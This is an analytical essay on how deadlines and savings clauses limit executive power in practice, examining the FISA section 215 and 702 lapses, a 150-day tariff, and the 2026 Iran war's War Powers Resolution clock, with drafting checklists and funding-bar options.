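The best argument for the exception, and for the present rule more generally, is that sanctions need to be continuous. If Congress misses a deadline by a week and a freeze on a foreign government's money lapses, that government can move the money abroad, and renewing the freeze will not bring it back. Targets of sanctions would also have a reason to wait for each deadline instead of negotiating.

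In Goitein's account, emergency powers give the executive a temporary boost until the emergency passes or Congress has time to change the law. Congress has had more than four decades to put the Iran sanctions into an ordinary statute with no expiry date. A drafter could therefore let existing sanctions continue for a few years while Congress decides which to make permanent. This would be a lot of work, and Congress might not finish it, but permanently exempting the sanctions would remove any pressure to start.

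Workload is a weaker objection. If all 47 emergencies needed approval every year, the bill's limits would allow up to 14 hours of Senate debate on each, or 658 hours. That would be a serious burden, even if most renewals took far less time, but with the exception, few renewals would need a vote. New declarations would also be manageable. Trump made eleven between January 2025 and June 2026, as many as Biden made in four years by the count in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Even at that pace, Congress would consider fewer than one a month, far fewer than the thousands of deportation cases that defeated the approval rule of 1948.

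Defenders of the present rule can also point out that Presidents have mostly shown restraint. Healy cited Brennan Center research that Presidents had never used nearly 70% of the available powers. He and Goitein both found this restraint remarkable given how few legal limits there are, but neither thought Congress should rely on it. Healy argued that the norms behind it had eroded over the previous two administrations.

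The bill does least to address the objection that a House majority could refuse to approve a response to a real disaster until the President gave way on something unrelated, such as a spending bill. The fast track makes this harder because leaders cannot hold the resolution in committee and members cannot attach other demands to it. But a majority can still vote no, and either house may change its own procedures at any time, as the bill states. The present rule also allows hard bargaining, but it gives the President the advantage. In 2019 the President lost a budget fight, declared an emergency to fund the wall anyway, and needed the support of only a third of one house to keep it in force.

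## Check what actually stops when a power lapses

National emergencies almost never end against a President's wishes, because he can renew them himself. Several surveillance powers, by contrast, expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress let expiry dates pass in 2015, 2020 and 2026. After the 2020 and 2026 lapses, the government could still use the expired power for much of the work it was already doing.

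Savings clauses let activity begun or authorised before a power lapses continue afterwards. Without one, agents might have to drop a wiretap on a suspected spy because the two houses of the legislature disagreed about something else. But a broad savings clause can preserve nearly everything the power was for.

The expired powers were all part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Under FISA, the government asks a special court, which works mostly in secret, to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence.

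### Section 215 and the one-day lapse of 2015

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Patriot Act widened FISA. Its section 215 let the court order a business to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. Until then the FBI could get records only from transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. Two other powers came to share section 215's expiry date. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person who keeps changing phones. The other, the "lone wolf" provision of 2004, covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

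Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight later extensions, four of which lasted three months or less. These were bridge extensions, short renewals that move a deadline without settling the dispute. One was a section of a defence spending act.

From 2006 the government used section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. Congress renewed the power four times between 2006 and 2013, when the press revealed the programme. Congress missed the next deadline, 1 June 2015, but enacted the USA FREEDOM Act a day later. The Act restored the three powers until December 2019 and changed section 215.

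The government now had to name a specific person, account, address or device, and could no longer ask for all the records of a state or a company such as Verizon. In terrorism cases, a single order could still produce records one step beyond the named number's own calls. If Alice had called Bob, and Bob had called Charles, an order for Alice's number could also produce the record of Bob's call to Charles.

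The lapse was too short to have much effect. The intelligence agencies reported no disruption, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The reforms probably owed more to the approaching deadline, which gave opponents of bulk collection a renewal to block, and to the leak, from which they learned what to object to.

### The lapse of 2020

The extension to December 2019 gave way to another bridge, to 15 March 2020. Then the two houses failed to agree on a text:

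1. On 11 March the House passed a three-year renewal. It would have ended the special authority for telephone records and barred the use of section 215 to get location data from phones. Members had no chance to amend it on the floor.
2. On 15 March the three powers expired.
3. The next day the Senate's majority leader, Mitch McConnell, knew that the House bill could not advance without a debate on amendments. He offered a 77-day extension with no reforms, and the Senate passed it without debate. EFF (2020) expected the House to agree. The House left town without voting on it.
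4. In May the Senate took up the House bill and adopted an amendment by Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, by 77 votes to 19. It gave independent advisers a larger role before the surveillance court and required the government to disclose evidence that weakened its case. The Senate passed the amended bill on 14 May.
5. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped a planned vote on the Senate's version. On 1 June the House asked for a conference, in which members of both houses settle on one text. As Liu records, nothing further happened.

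The House had voted for one renewal of Section 215 and the Senate for two, but the section expired because the houses never passed the same bill. The vote counts for a default-to-stop rule do not show this risk because they are based on a single bill.

Most of FISA's wording on the three powers returned to its form on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. For a new investigation, the FBI could again seek records only from the four kinds of business, and it had to give specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent, instead of showing that they were relevant.

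The savings clause preserved the wider powers for any investigation that began before the lapse, and for any offence or possible offence committed before it. The clause has no end date. An inquiry into a foreign intelligence service can stay open for decades, and investigators might treat a new suspect as part of it. EFF warned that broad reliance on the clause would defeat the purpose of an expiry date, and asked the surveillance court to limit it publicly.

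There is little public information about how much the lapse hampered investigators. They could still use other parts of FISA and ordinary criminal investigative tools. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already having problems with its call-records programme, the best-known use of section 215. In 2018 it deleted three years of call records after finding that it had received data it was not entitled to, and by 2019 it was reportedly considering ending the programme. The Justice Department said in 2009 that it had never used the lone-wolf power.

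Congress may have let these powers lapse because the agencies could manage without them, so section 215 doesn't show that lapses generally do little harm.

### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, with an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves a certification, a set of rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, rather than each target. A certification lasts for up to a year.

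When a target writes to an American, the American's messages end up in the same database. FBI agents can search it for a particular American without a warrant. Both parties have been divided for almost two decades over whether agents should need one, and in 2024 a House amendment to require warrants failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) describes the night House leaders tried to replace it. They first offered a five-year extension with limited reforms, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. They then tried the 18-month extension without changes that the White House wanted, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to defeat it. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House settled for a ten-day extension.

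On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a central bank digital dollar to win over Republican holdouts, though the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly said the Senate would not accept it. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead, and the House agreed by 261 to 111 hours before the deadline, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports.

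These short-term extensions moved the deadline to 12 June but did not bring the sides closer. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's three-year bill (*Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone). By then Trump had created a new obstacle by choosing Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as temporary head of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

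On 11 June the House rejected another three-week extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it. If those 19 Republicans had voted for the extension, it would have had a majority. Section 702 expired the next day.

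Five days later, Trump wrote that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, a voter identification and elections bill.

| Who could hold up renewal | What they wanted in return |
|---|---|
| Privacy-minded members of both parties | A warrant before searches for Americans |
| Republican holdouts in the House | A ban on a central bank digital currency |
| Democrats in both houses | Pulte's removal, and later a confirmed permanent director |
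| The President | The SAVE America Act |

Only the first demand concerned the terms of section 702. The second was about a currency that did not exist, though supporters of the demand feared the government would use it to watch people's spending. The third was about who would hold the power, which a legislature can reasonably consider before granting it. The last came from the President, who most wanted the power back. A drafter who chooses a default-to-stop rule should therefore expect people, possibly including the President, to use a deadline to get things unrelated to the power.

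### Why the collection went on

On 17 March 2026, about a month before the April deadline, the surveillance court approved a new certification. The order is still secret, but lawmakers and their aides have said it lasts a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the savings clause, any order, authorisation or directive issued before the lapse continues until its own expiry date. Companies must still obey directives, which are government instructions to cooperate. The court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, and they keep their legal protection against customers who sue. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

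Congress set a two-year limit in 2024, but with the two bridges and the savings clause, the power will have run for almost three years. Because the executive applies for the certification, it can obtain one shortly before the power expires and keep using the power for most of another year.

Roll Call notes that nobody has tested this reading of the clause in court since the lapse. But there is a precedent from an earlier surveillance law, the Protect America Act, which expired in 2008 with a similar clause. A company resisted a directive issued before the expiry, and the surveillance court held that the directive was still in force and that the court could compel the company to obey. An appeals court upheld the result without discussing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction.

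Because the certification approves rules rather than individual targets, the agencies can presumably keep adding targets until March. It is less clear whether they could compel a company that had no directive on 12 June, since the clause preserves only directives the government had already issued.

### The effect so far

Before the lapse, officials and members of both parties predicted serious harm. Johnson said roughly 65% of the President's daily intelligence briefing depended on section 702. Some phone carriers suggested they might stop taking part for fear of lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

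In November Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone, which cites *The Intercept*. He still asked Congress to act soon, in case companies began refusing to cooperate. Because Clayton wanted the law renewed, he had reason to stress the damage, so his testimony is good evidence that collection had not fallen much. It does not show what will happen once the certification expires.

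Congress behaved accordingly. A month after the deadline members had called make-or-break, the House was waiting for the Senate, and attention had moved to a budget bill. One Republican representative told Roll Call, "It's not really dark."

The savings clause also changed the bargaining. A disruptive lapse would have helped those offering a clean extension, as in the voting examples. This lapse disrupted very little, so opponents had little to lose by refusing. The clause moved the real deadline past the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses.

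### The attempt to renew it in December

Supporters of section 702 wanted to act before the new Congress met in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes supports the programme and is in line to chair the committee, so he was urging Congress to act while his own party was still in the minority.

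The Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to add section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress always passes. "We don't have two weeks to work just on FISA," he said (Macon, 2026, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also thought renewal would have to be part of something larger. The Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA wrote to congressional leaders asking them to act by 9 December.

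The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed using the defence bill to renew section 702, and Senator Dick Durbin thought that renewal before the new year was unrealistic. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) covered a campaign by 27 advocacy groups, which asked Congress to keep section 702 out of every must-pass bill. They worried that members would have to choose between the whole defence bill and a separate vote on warrants.

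By 4 December 2026 Congress had not restored the power. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net, reports that in mid-November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include it. Government funding was due to run out after 11 December, so a spending bill could also restore the power. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes talks on a stopgap that would fund the government until late March. The new Congress would then have a must-pass spending bill at about the time the certification expires.

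If Congress has done nothing by 17 March 2027, most of the collection should stop. The government would need a separate court order for each target, with sworn facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had 349,823 targets in 2025. Many of them would not meet that test, and the court could hardly hear so many applications.

Even then, the executive might try to continue some of the work by other means. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to look for other ways to monitor the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Ending collection also would not by itself delete the messages agencies already hold. The dispute over warrants is about searching those messages, so a lapse could leave the most contested practice partly in place.

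### A tariff limited to 150 days

Congress set a tighter limit on one tariff power. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the President impose a tariff of up to 15% on imports when the country has a serious balance-of-payments deficit, which broadly means it pays out far more abroad than it takes in. The tariff can last up to 150 days, then lapses unless Congress passes an Act to extend it.

Trump turned to section 122 in February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled against his earlier tariffs. He set a 10% duty on most imports starting 24 February, so his authority to charge it would run out in late July unless Congress voted to extend it.

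Section 122 is stricter than the surveillance laws because no certification or open investigation can extend the duty past day 150. It is also easier to check whether the power has stopped, since importers can see on a customs bill whether the government is still charging the duty, while almost nobody outside the agencies can count intercepted emails.

The 150-day limit on emergency deficit duties has two gaps. The text does not clearly forbid the President from declaring a new deficit emergency on day 151 and starting again. Other trade laws also let the President impose duties, with no vote in Congress and no 150-day limit, after an investigation into imports that threaten national security or unfair practices by foreign governments. A President can spend the 150 days preparing those investigations and then replace the expiring duty with a lasting one. One can judge whether such a limit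 has worked by comparing the total duty on the same goods before and after the deadline.

### Whether expiry dates produce scrutiny

Supporters of sunset clauses hope that a deadline will make the legislature look closely at how the executive has used a power. The Patriot Act is a discouraging example. It put expiry dates on sixteen provisions, but at the first major renewal, in 2006, Congress made fourteen of them permanent and kept expiry dates only for section 215 and roving wiretaps.

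Emily Berman, a legal scholar, argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that expiry dates on counterterrorism powers had largely failed to produce the serious review that justifies them. Congress renewed section 215 four times while the telephone programme was secret, which supports her argument. The public could not object to a programme it did not know about, and the executive controlled most of the information. Members also had little to gain from voting no, since voters might blame them for the next attack but would probably never credit them for ending a needless power.

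Congress has also added safeguards when renewing these powers. The 2006 law that made fourteen provisions permanent also tightened section 215. It required the FBI to state facts showing that the records were relevant, let companies challenge an order in court, and allowed only three senior officials to request library and medical records. Congress added the limits on bulk collection in 2015. When it renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans. Even the failed House bill of April 2026 would have required a lawyer's approval for each of these searches and set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse.

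The effect of these changes is unclear. By the FBI's own count, searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Some of the fall may have come before the 2024 law, since the FBI had already adopted some of the rules it contained. An agency may well behave better in the years before a renewal vote, which would be a benefit of the deadline, but these figures cannot show that the FBI did.

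For decades, Congress skipped its six-monthly reviews of national emergencies without consequence. It has often handled surveillance deadlines badly, with short-term extensions and votes at two in the morning, but it could not ignore them without letting the surveillance power lapse.

On this evidence, an expiry date is a fairly good way to get a vote but a poor way to get an informed one. The most substantial reform, in 2015, came after a leak. In 2026 the law required the government to declassify the surveillance court's March opinion by 13 September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported later that month that the government had not done so. Macon reports that the court had found violations of the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and that the opinion was still secret in mid-November,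 when officials were pressing Congress to renew the power. Members who want a deadline to produce scrutiny would do well to insist on seeing such documents before they vote.

### Telling a real stop from a nominal one

Someone reading a draft clause can check most of this in advance:

1. **Find the last possible day.** Take the longest order, contract or certification that the executive could obtain the day before the power expires, and add its length to the expiry date. For section 702 this added up to a year.
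2. **Look for categories with no end.** A savings clause for "investigations" or "programmes" already begun may never run out. A final date for all saved activity closes this gap.
3. **Separate finishing from starting.** Completing a search that a court has approved is different from adding new targets under the same approval. The clause should specify which of these it permits.
4. **List the other laws.** If another statute would support the same activity, the lapse may change only the legal citation. This includes any constitutional power that the executive claims.
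5. **Check for a restart.** Unless the clause forbids it, the executive may be able to declare the same emergency again the next morning.
6. **Decide what happens to what the executive already has.** It may hold data, money or equipment that it could not lawfully acquire after the lapse. It will probably keep and use them unless the clause provides otherwise.
7. **Ask who still has to cooperate.** If companies must still obey old directives and remain safe from lawsuits, they have little reason to stop.
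8. **Pick something to measure.** Name a quantity that should fall after the lapse, such as messages collected or duties charged, and require someone outside the agency to report it. If the figure has not moved after a few months, the power has lapsed only on paper.

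## Make the deadline bind the executive

Collection under section 702 continued past its deadline because Congress had written a savings clause that allowed it. The 2026 war with Iran continued past its deadline without authorisation from Congress. The law required the President to stop by 1 May unless Congress authorised the war, but American forces kept blockading Iranian ports and in July resumed strikes on targets in Iran.

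The President could get past the deadline because his own lawyers decided whether it applied, and because he already had the troops, ships and money he needed. When an executive can do this, a default-to-stop rule works as a default-to-continue rule, and opponents again need two-thirds of both houses to end the activity.

### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to limit wars that it had not authorised. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date it was due, unless Congress has declared war or authorised the fighting. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely. Congress can also direct him to withdraw at any time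 by concurrent resolution. A committee has 15 days to report the resolution, the full house then has three days to vote, and the same limits apply in the other house. *Chadha* probably makes such a resolution unenforceable, so in 1983 Congress added a fast track for joint resolutions, but only in the Senate.

*What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) describes a gap left by the 1983 fix. Members of the House can force a vote only on a concurrent resolution, which is not legally binding. Senators can force a vote on a joint resolution, which would bind the President if it became law, but House leaders can refuse to schedule it and the President can veto it.

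### How the Iran war passed the deadline

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, which put the deadline at 1 May. He ordered a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and later extended it. The Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April it disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire, and marines then boarded and seized it.

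As the deadline approached, Republican senator John Curtis wrote that he would not support military action beyond 60 days without congressional approval, and Josh Hawley, also a Republican, said "the statute does need to be followed", according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that the ceasefire had stopped the 60-day clock. On 1 May Trump went further, writing to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

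The deadline depends on whether the ceasefire paused the 60-day clock or ended the hostilities. The ceasefire came 36 days after the notice. If it only paused the clock, the President had 24 days left when fighting resumed. If it ended the hostilities, new fighting would start a new 60-day clock. A President could then fight for 59 days, call a short truce and begin again, as often as he liked.

Shooting resumed within days. On 4 May the Navy began Project Freedom, an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but he called the attacks "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations". Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, implying that the old deadline did not cover it.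 Trump suspended the operation on 6 May, reportedly because diplomats asked him to.

After the ceasefire collapsed, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted on 7 July, and by 22 July American forces had struck Iran on twelve nights in a row. If the ceasefire had only paused the 60-day clock, the remaining 24 days ran out on 31 July. If it had ended the earlier hostilities, the new 60 days ran out by 7 September, unless the administration counted another pause. Kelly (2026) reports in *Democrats’ Plan to End Funding for Iran War Leaves Open What Comes Next* that in late November Trump was alternating between threats of new attacks and a plan to hold out with sanctions and a naval blockade.

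### The votes in Congress

By 19 November Congress had voted on the war 21 times, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. In April opponents of the war lost by one vote in the House and by three in the Senate. On 30 April Susan Collins became the second Republican senator to join them, citing the 60-day limit. On 19 May, with several Republicans absent, the Senate voted to bring a joint resolution out of committee.

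The House passed a concurrent resolution on 3 June, and the Senate adopted it on 23 June. It was the first time both houses had adopted one under the 1973 procedure. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

The next day Trump had a contentious meeting with Republican senators. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* describes how several of them then changed their votes and the joint resolution stalled. Trump would have had to veto that resolution, but he could ignore the measure the Senate had approved the day before.

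The weakness of the concurrent resolution also gave senators a reason to vote against later ones. Thom Tillis, a Republican, supported one in September (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*) but voted no in November, telling CBS News that the measure "doesn't go to the president, so it's just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). Bill Cassidy, also a Republican, voted yes in June but no in September and November (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*).

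| Date in 2026 | Vote | For–against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House, concurrent resolution | 213–214 | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate, joint resolution | 47–50 | Anderson |
| 19 May | Senate, to bring a joint resolution out of committee | 50–47 | Anderson |
| 3 June | House, concurrent resolution | 215–208 | Anderson |
| 23 June | Senate, the same concurrent resolution | 50–48 | ABC News |
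| 23 July | House, new resolution | 214–208 | CBS News |
| 23 July | Senate, separate resolution | 47–49 | CBS News |
| 15 September | House, concurrent resolution | 220–204 | Outlook India |
| 24 September | Senate, resolution to end the war | 49–50 | DeCamp |
| 19 November | Senate, the House resolution of 15 September | 48–51 | Murray |

If the war had needed Congress's approval in practice, Trump would have had to win a majority in each house. In June, majorities in both houses voted that he should end it.

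The Resolution also made approval harder than it needed to be. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, tried to introduce an authorisation that would have let some of the fighting continue and set measures of success and conditions for leaving. Senate leaders refused to fast-track it because the Resolution allows this only for authorisations introduced at least 30 days before the deadline. Members who had waited to see how the war was going were therefore too late to use the fast track.

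### The legal dispute

The administration's argument about the clock had precedents. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that "hostilities" meant units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. Under that definition, a ceasefire ends hostilities. In the 1980s the Reagan administration treated a series of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate events, each with its own report and its own clock. The Biden administration did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Executive lawyers have also argued that forces on a lawful mission who shoot back when attacked have not been sent into hostilities, an argument that would cover Project Freedom.

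Executive lawyers also make a broader constitutional argument that the President may use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and stays short of a "war" in its nature, scope and duration. They rely on two centuries in which Presidents did so and Congress mostly let them. Trump said it would be "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek approval after 60 days, though he did not make that claim in his letter of 1 May. The White House also denied that a concurrent resolution, such as the one in June, could bind him.

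Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) sets out the critics' answer. The law covers imminent hostilities as well as actual fighting. The House committee that wrote it in 1973 explained that "hostilities" included a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. The Supreme Court, the Justice Department and the Defense Department have all treated a blockade as an act of war. In any case, shots were fired on 19 April and 4 May. Trump told an audience in Florida "We're in a war" on the day he sent his letter.

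The critics also cite the Justice Department against the President's constitutional claim. In 1980 its lawyers concluded that Congress may generally limit the use of the armed forces to 60 days. They repeated much of this in 1993 but made an exception for some circumstances.

Commentators agreed less about the June resolution. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote that Congress had directed a withdrawal and "the President must comply". Anderson thinks the resolution lacks the force of law, but that it weakens the claim that Congress has accepted the President's practice and might make a judge more willing to hear a case.

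The critics have the better argument on the 60-day limit. The President was enforcing a blockade and threatening to resume the war at any moment, so it is hard to describe hostilities as anything but imminent. The administration's position on the concurrent resolution is stronger. But the quality of the arguments made little practical difference. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, observes that nothing stops a President from acting on such a theory if he and his senior advisers find it persuasive enough.

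### Who has to cooperate after a deadline

A lapse constrains the executive most when the executive needs help from people who would take a risk by giving it. In the ship example, the owner can refuse to hand over the ship on day 91 and ask a court to protect him. The President's lawyers may argue that the power continues, but they have to persuade a judge as well as the President.

| Who does the work | What changes when their legal cover ends | What they can do |
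|---|---|---|
| A phone company that hands over messages | Its customers may be able to sue it | Refuse, and make the government go to court |
| An importer who pays an emergency duty | It no longer owes the money | Challenge the bill |
| A contractor that supplies equipment | The government may be unable to pay it | Stop work until someone shows valid authority |
| A soldier or government analyst | Often nothing, since pay and orders continue | Refuse, and risk punishment or a career |

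The 2025 tariffs depended on businesses paying them. Some of those businesses sued, and Trump ended the tariffs on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him. The Iran war depended mainly on people under his command, and it continued after both houses had voted to end it.

An executive that needs outsiders' help to use a power may still get that help after the deadline. The savings clause for section 702, for example, left phone companies bound to cooperate and protected from lawsuits. A government can also promise to cover a contractor's losses, and a firm that depends on government business may be reluctant to question a request. A drafter who relies on outsiders to enforce the deadline should therefore end their legal protection on the same day as the power.

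War is close to the other extreme. The administration could fight the Iran war with forces it already had and weapons it had already bought. In May it put the war's cost at about $29 billion, but it had not been open about how it was paying or how long the money would last, according to Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War*.

This advantage wears off. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put the cost at $48.3 billion by November, and the military had run down its stock of weapons. The President then needed Congress to pay for replacements, which gave his opponents leverage. The executive can ignore a deadline more easily while it still has plenty of money and supplies than when it needs more.

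Anderson makes a good case that the deadline still had some effect. Trump wrote a letter claiming to have complied with it, and his officials presented Project Freedom as a temporary and separate mission. The deadline also gave Republicans such as Collins a reason to oppose their own President based on the law rather than the war. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since the war was also unpopular and had raised the price of petrol. At most, the deadline helped opponents win votes that did not bind the President.

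### Barring the money

Congress has ended military operations by refusing to pay for them. Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026) describes how Congress stopped the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have cut off the money at once. With a government shutdown approaching, he accepted a compromise that barred spending on combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August. The law also covered money from earlier statutes, so the military could not use funds it already held.

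A 1994 law on Somalia was narrower. It barred the use of money "appropriated in this act" for a continuous military presence after 30 September, except to protect American personnel. That wording would have left more room for a President who had other money or interpreted protection broadly.

Each of these bars needed the President's signature, which he had reason to give because he needed the rest of the bill. An automatic bar is written into the original power, so spending becomes unlawful on the day the power ends, without another bill for the President to sign. Two bills to reform the War Powers Resolution, the National Security Powers Act and the National Security Reform and Accountability Act, would do this for unauthorised military action. By March 2026 neither had received a vote.

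For work that the executive does with its own staff, an automatic bar is probably the most useful addition to a deadline. Even staff who accept the President's theory about the deadline need someone to approve the payments. It also has weaknesses:

- The executive decides, at least at first, which payments the bar covers. Soldiers' wages and fuel look the same whether a ship is on patrol or enforcing a blockade.
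- An exception for defence is hard to leave out and easy to stretch. The administration called Project Freedom defensive.
- A later spending bill can undo the bar. In 1999 the Clinton administration kept bombing Kosovo past 60 days on the theory that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it.

The War Powers Resolution tries to stop presidents from treating funding for a military operation as approval of it. Executive branch lawyers argue that one Congress cannot impose such a rule on later ones, and that the rule creates at most a presumption. Anderson therefore advises legislators to restate in each new spending bill that funding is not approval.

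Congress was negotiating a bar of this kind in December 2026. Democratic senators led by Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine had drafted a condition for the short-term bill that would fund the government after 11 December. The condition would prohibit spending on force against Iran until Congress authorised that force, but would allow defensive action. In return, Democrats would agree to billions of dollars for new weapons, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026). Rainey describes the draft as meant to restrict new funding, so it might not cover money the Pentagon already had.

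On 1 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said he would like to think a compromise was possible. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, reportedly said he would not support any limit on the President's ability to act in Iran. The two sides had no agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

The new Congress will not be able to impose a bar by itself. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. They are projected to have 258 representatives, 32 short of an override. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that Democrats will have to wait for bills that give them leverage over a veto, and will probably need some Republican votes even then.

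A general shutdown is a poor substitute for a targeted bar. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee in 2027, said that "shutting the government down does not end the war". A shutdown would hurt people who have nothing to do with Iran, and members of Congress would face pressure to reopen the government before the military ran short of anything.

### The two-year limit on army money

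The Constitution itself makes army funding lapse if Congress does nothing. Congress may not provide money to raise and support armies for more than two years at a time. The money runs out unless Congress passes a new bill, and the President cannot use a veto to extend it. Unlike a limit set by statute, this one also binds later Congresses.

The limit is a crude check, though. Two years is a long time for an unauthorised war. The limit does not apply to the navy, which enforced the blockade of Iran, and government lawyers have long read it as excluding weapons and equipment. Above all, letting the money lapse to stop the army fighting in one place would leave it unpaid everywhere, and almost no member would vote for that. As with the old bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's example, a fallback this bad makes it easier to win approval for whatever is proposed.

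A drafter can apply the idea on a smaller scale by giving an emergency activity its own account, which Congress must refill at short intervals. If Congress does not act, the activity runs out of money without affecting the funding of anything else. The executive may move money in from other accounts, so the clause must also forbid transfers.

### Making officials personally liable

A law can also punish officials who continue an activity after its deadline. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided. But the prosecutors work for the President, who can pardon anyone they convict. An official who relied on a Justice Department opinion would have a strong defence, and the department could write an opinion like the one behind the letter of 1 May.

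Requiring repayment may work better than threatening prison. An official who must repay any unlawful payment she certifies has a reason to ask for clear authority before she signs. However, the burden would fall on fairly junior people, and some would refuse lawful payments. The sums in a war are also far beyond what anyone could repay, so a modest fixed penalty would be more credible.

### Giving someone the right to sue

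Congress can attach a right to sue to an emergency power and tell courts to decide quickly. This usually helps, but courts have mostly declined to decide war powers suits, and a statute cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff have suffered a real injury.

The choice of plaintiff therefore matters a great deal:

- **Service members** can point to the danger they face, and courts allowed such suits during the Vietnam War. The military can end a case by reassigning the person who brought it, and a professional soldier may fear for her career.
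- **States** have less to fear from the President. Anderson suggests that California and Virginia might sue because their universities may have to refund tuition when students are called up. He thinks this would give them at least a "colorable" claim, meaning one that a court could take seriously.
- **A house of Congress** might argue that the President had deprived it of the chance to vote the war down. Individual members usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

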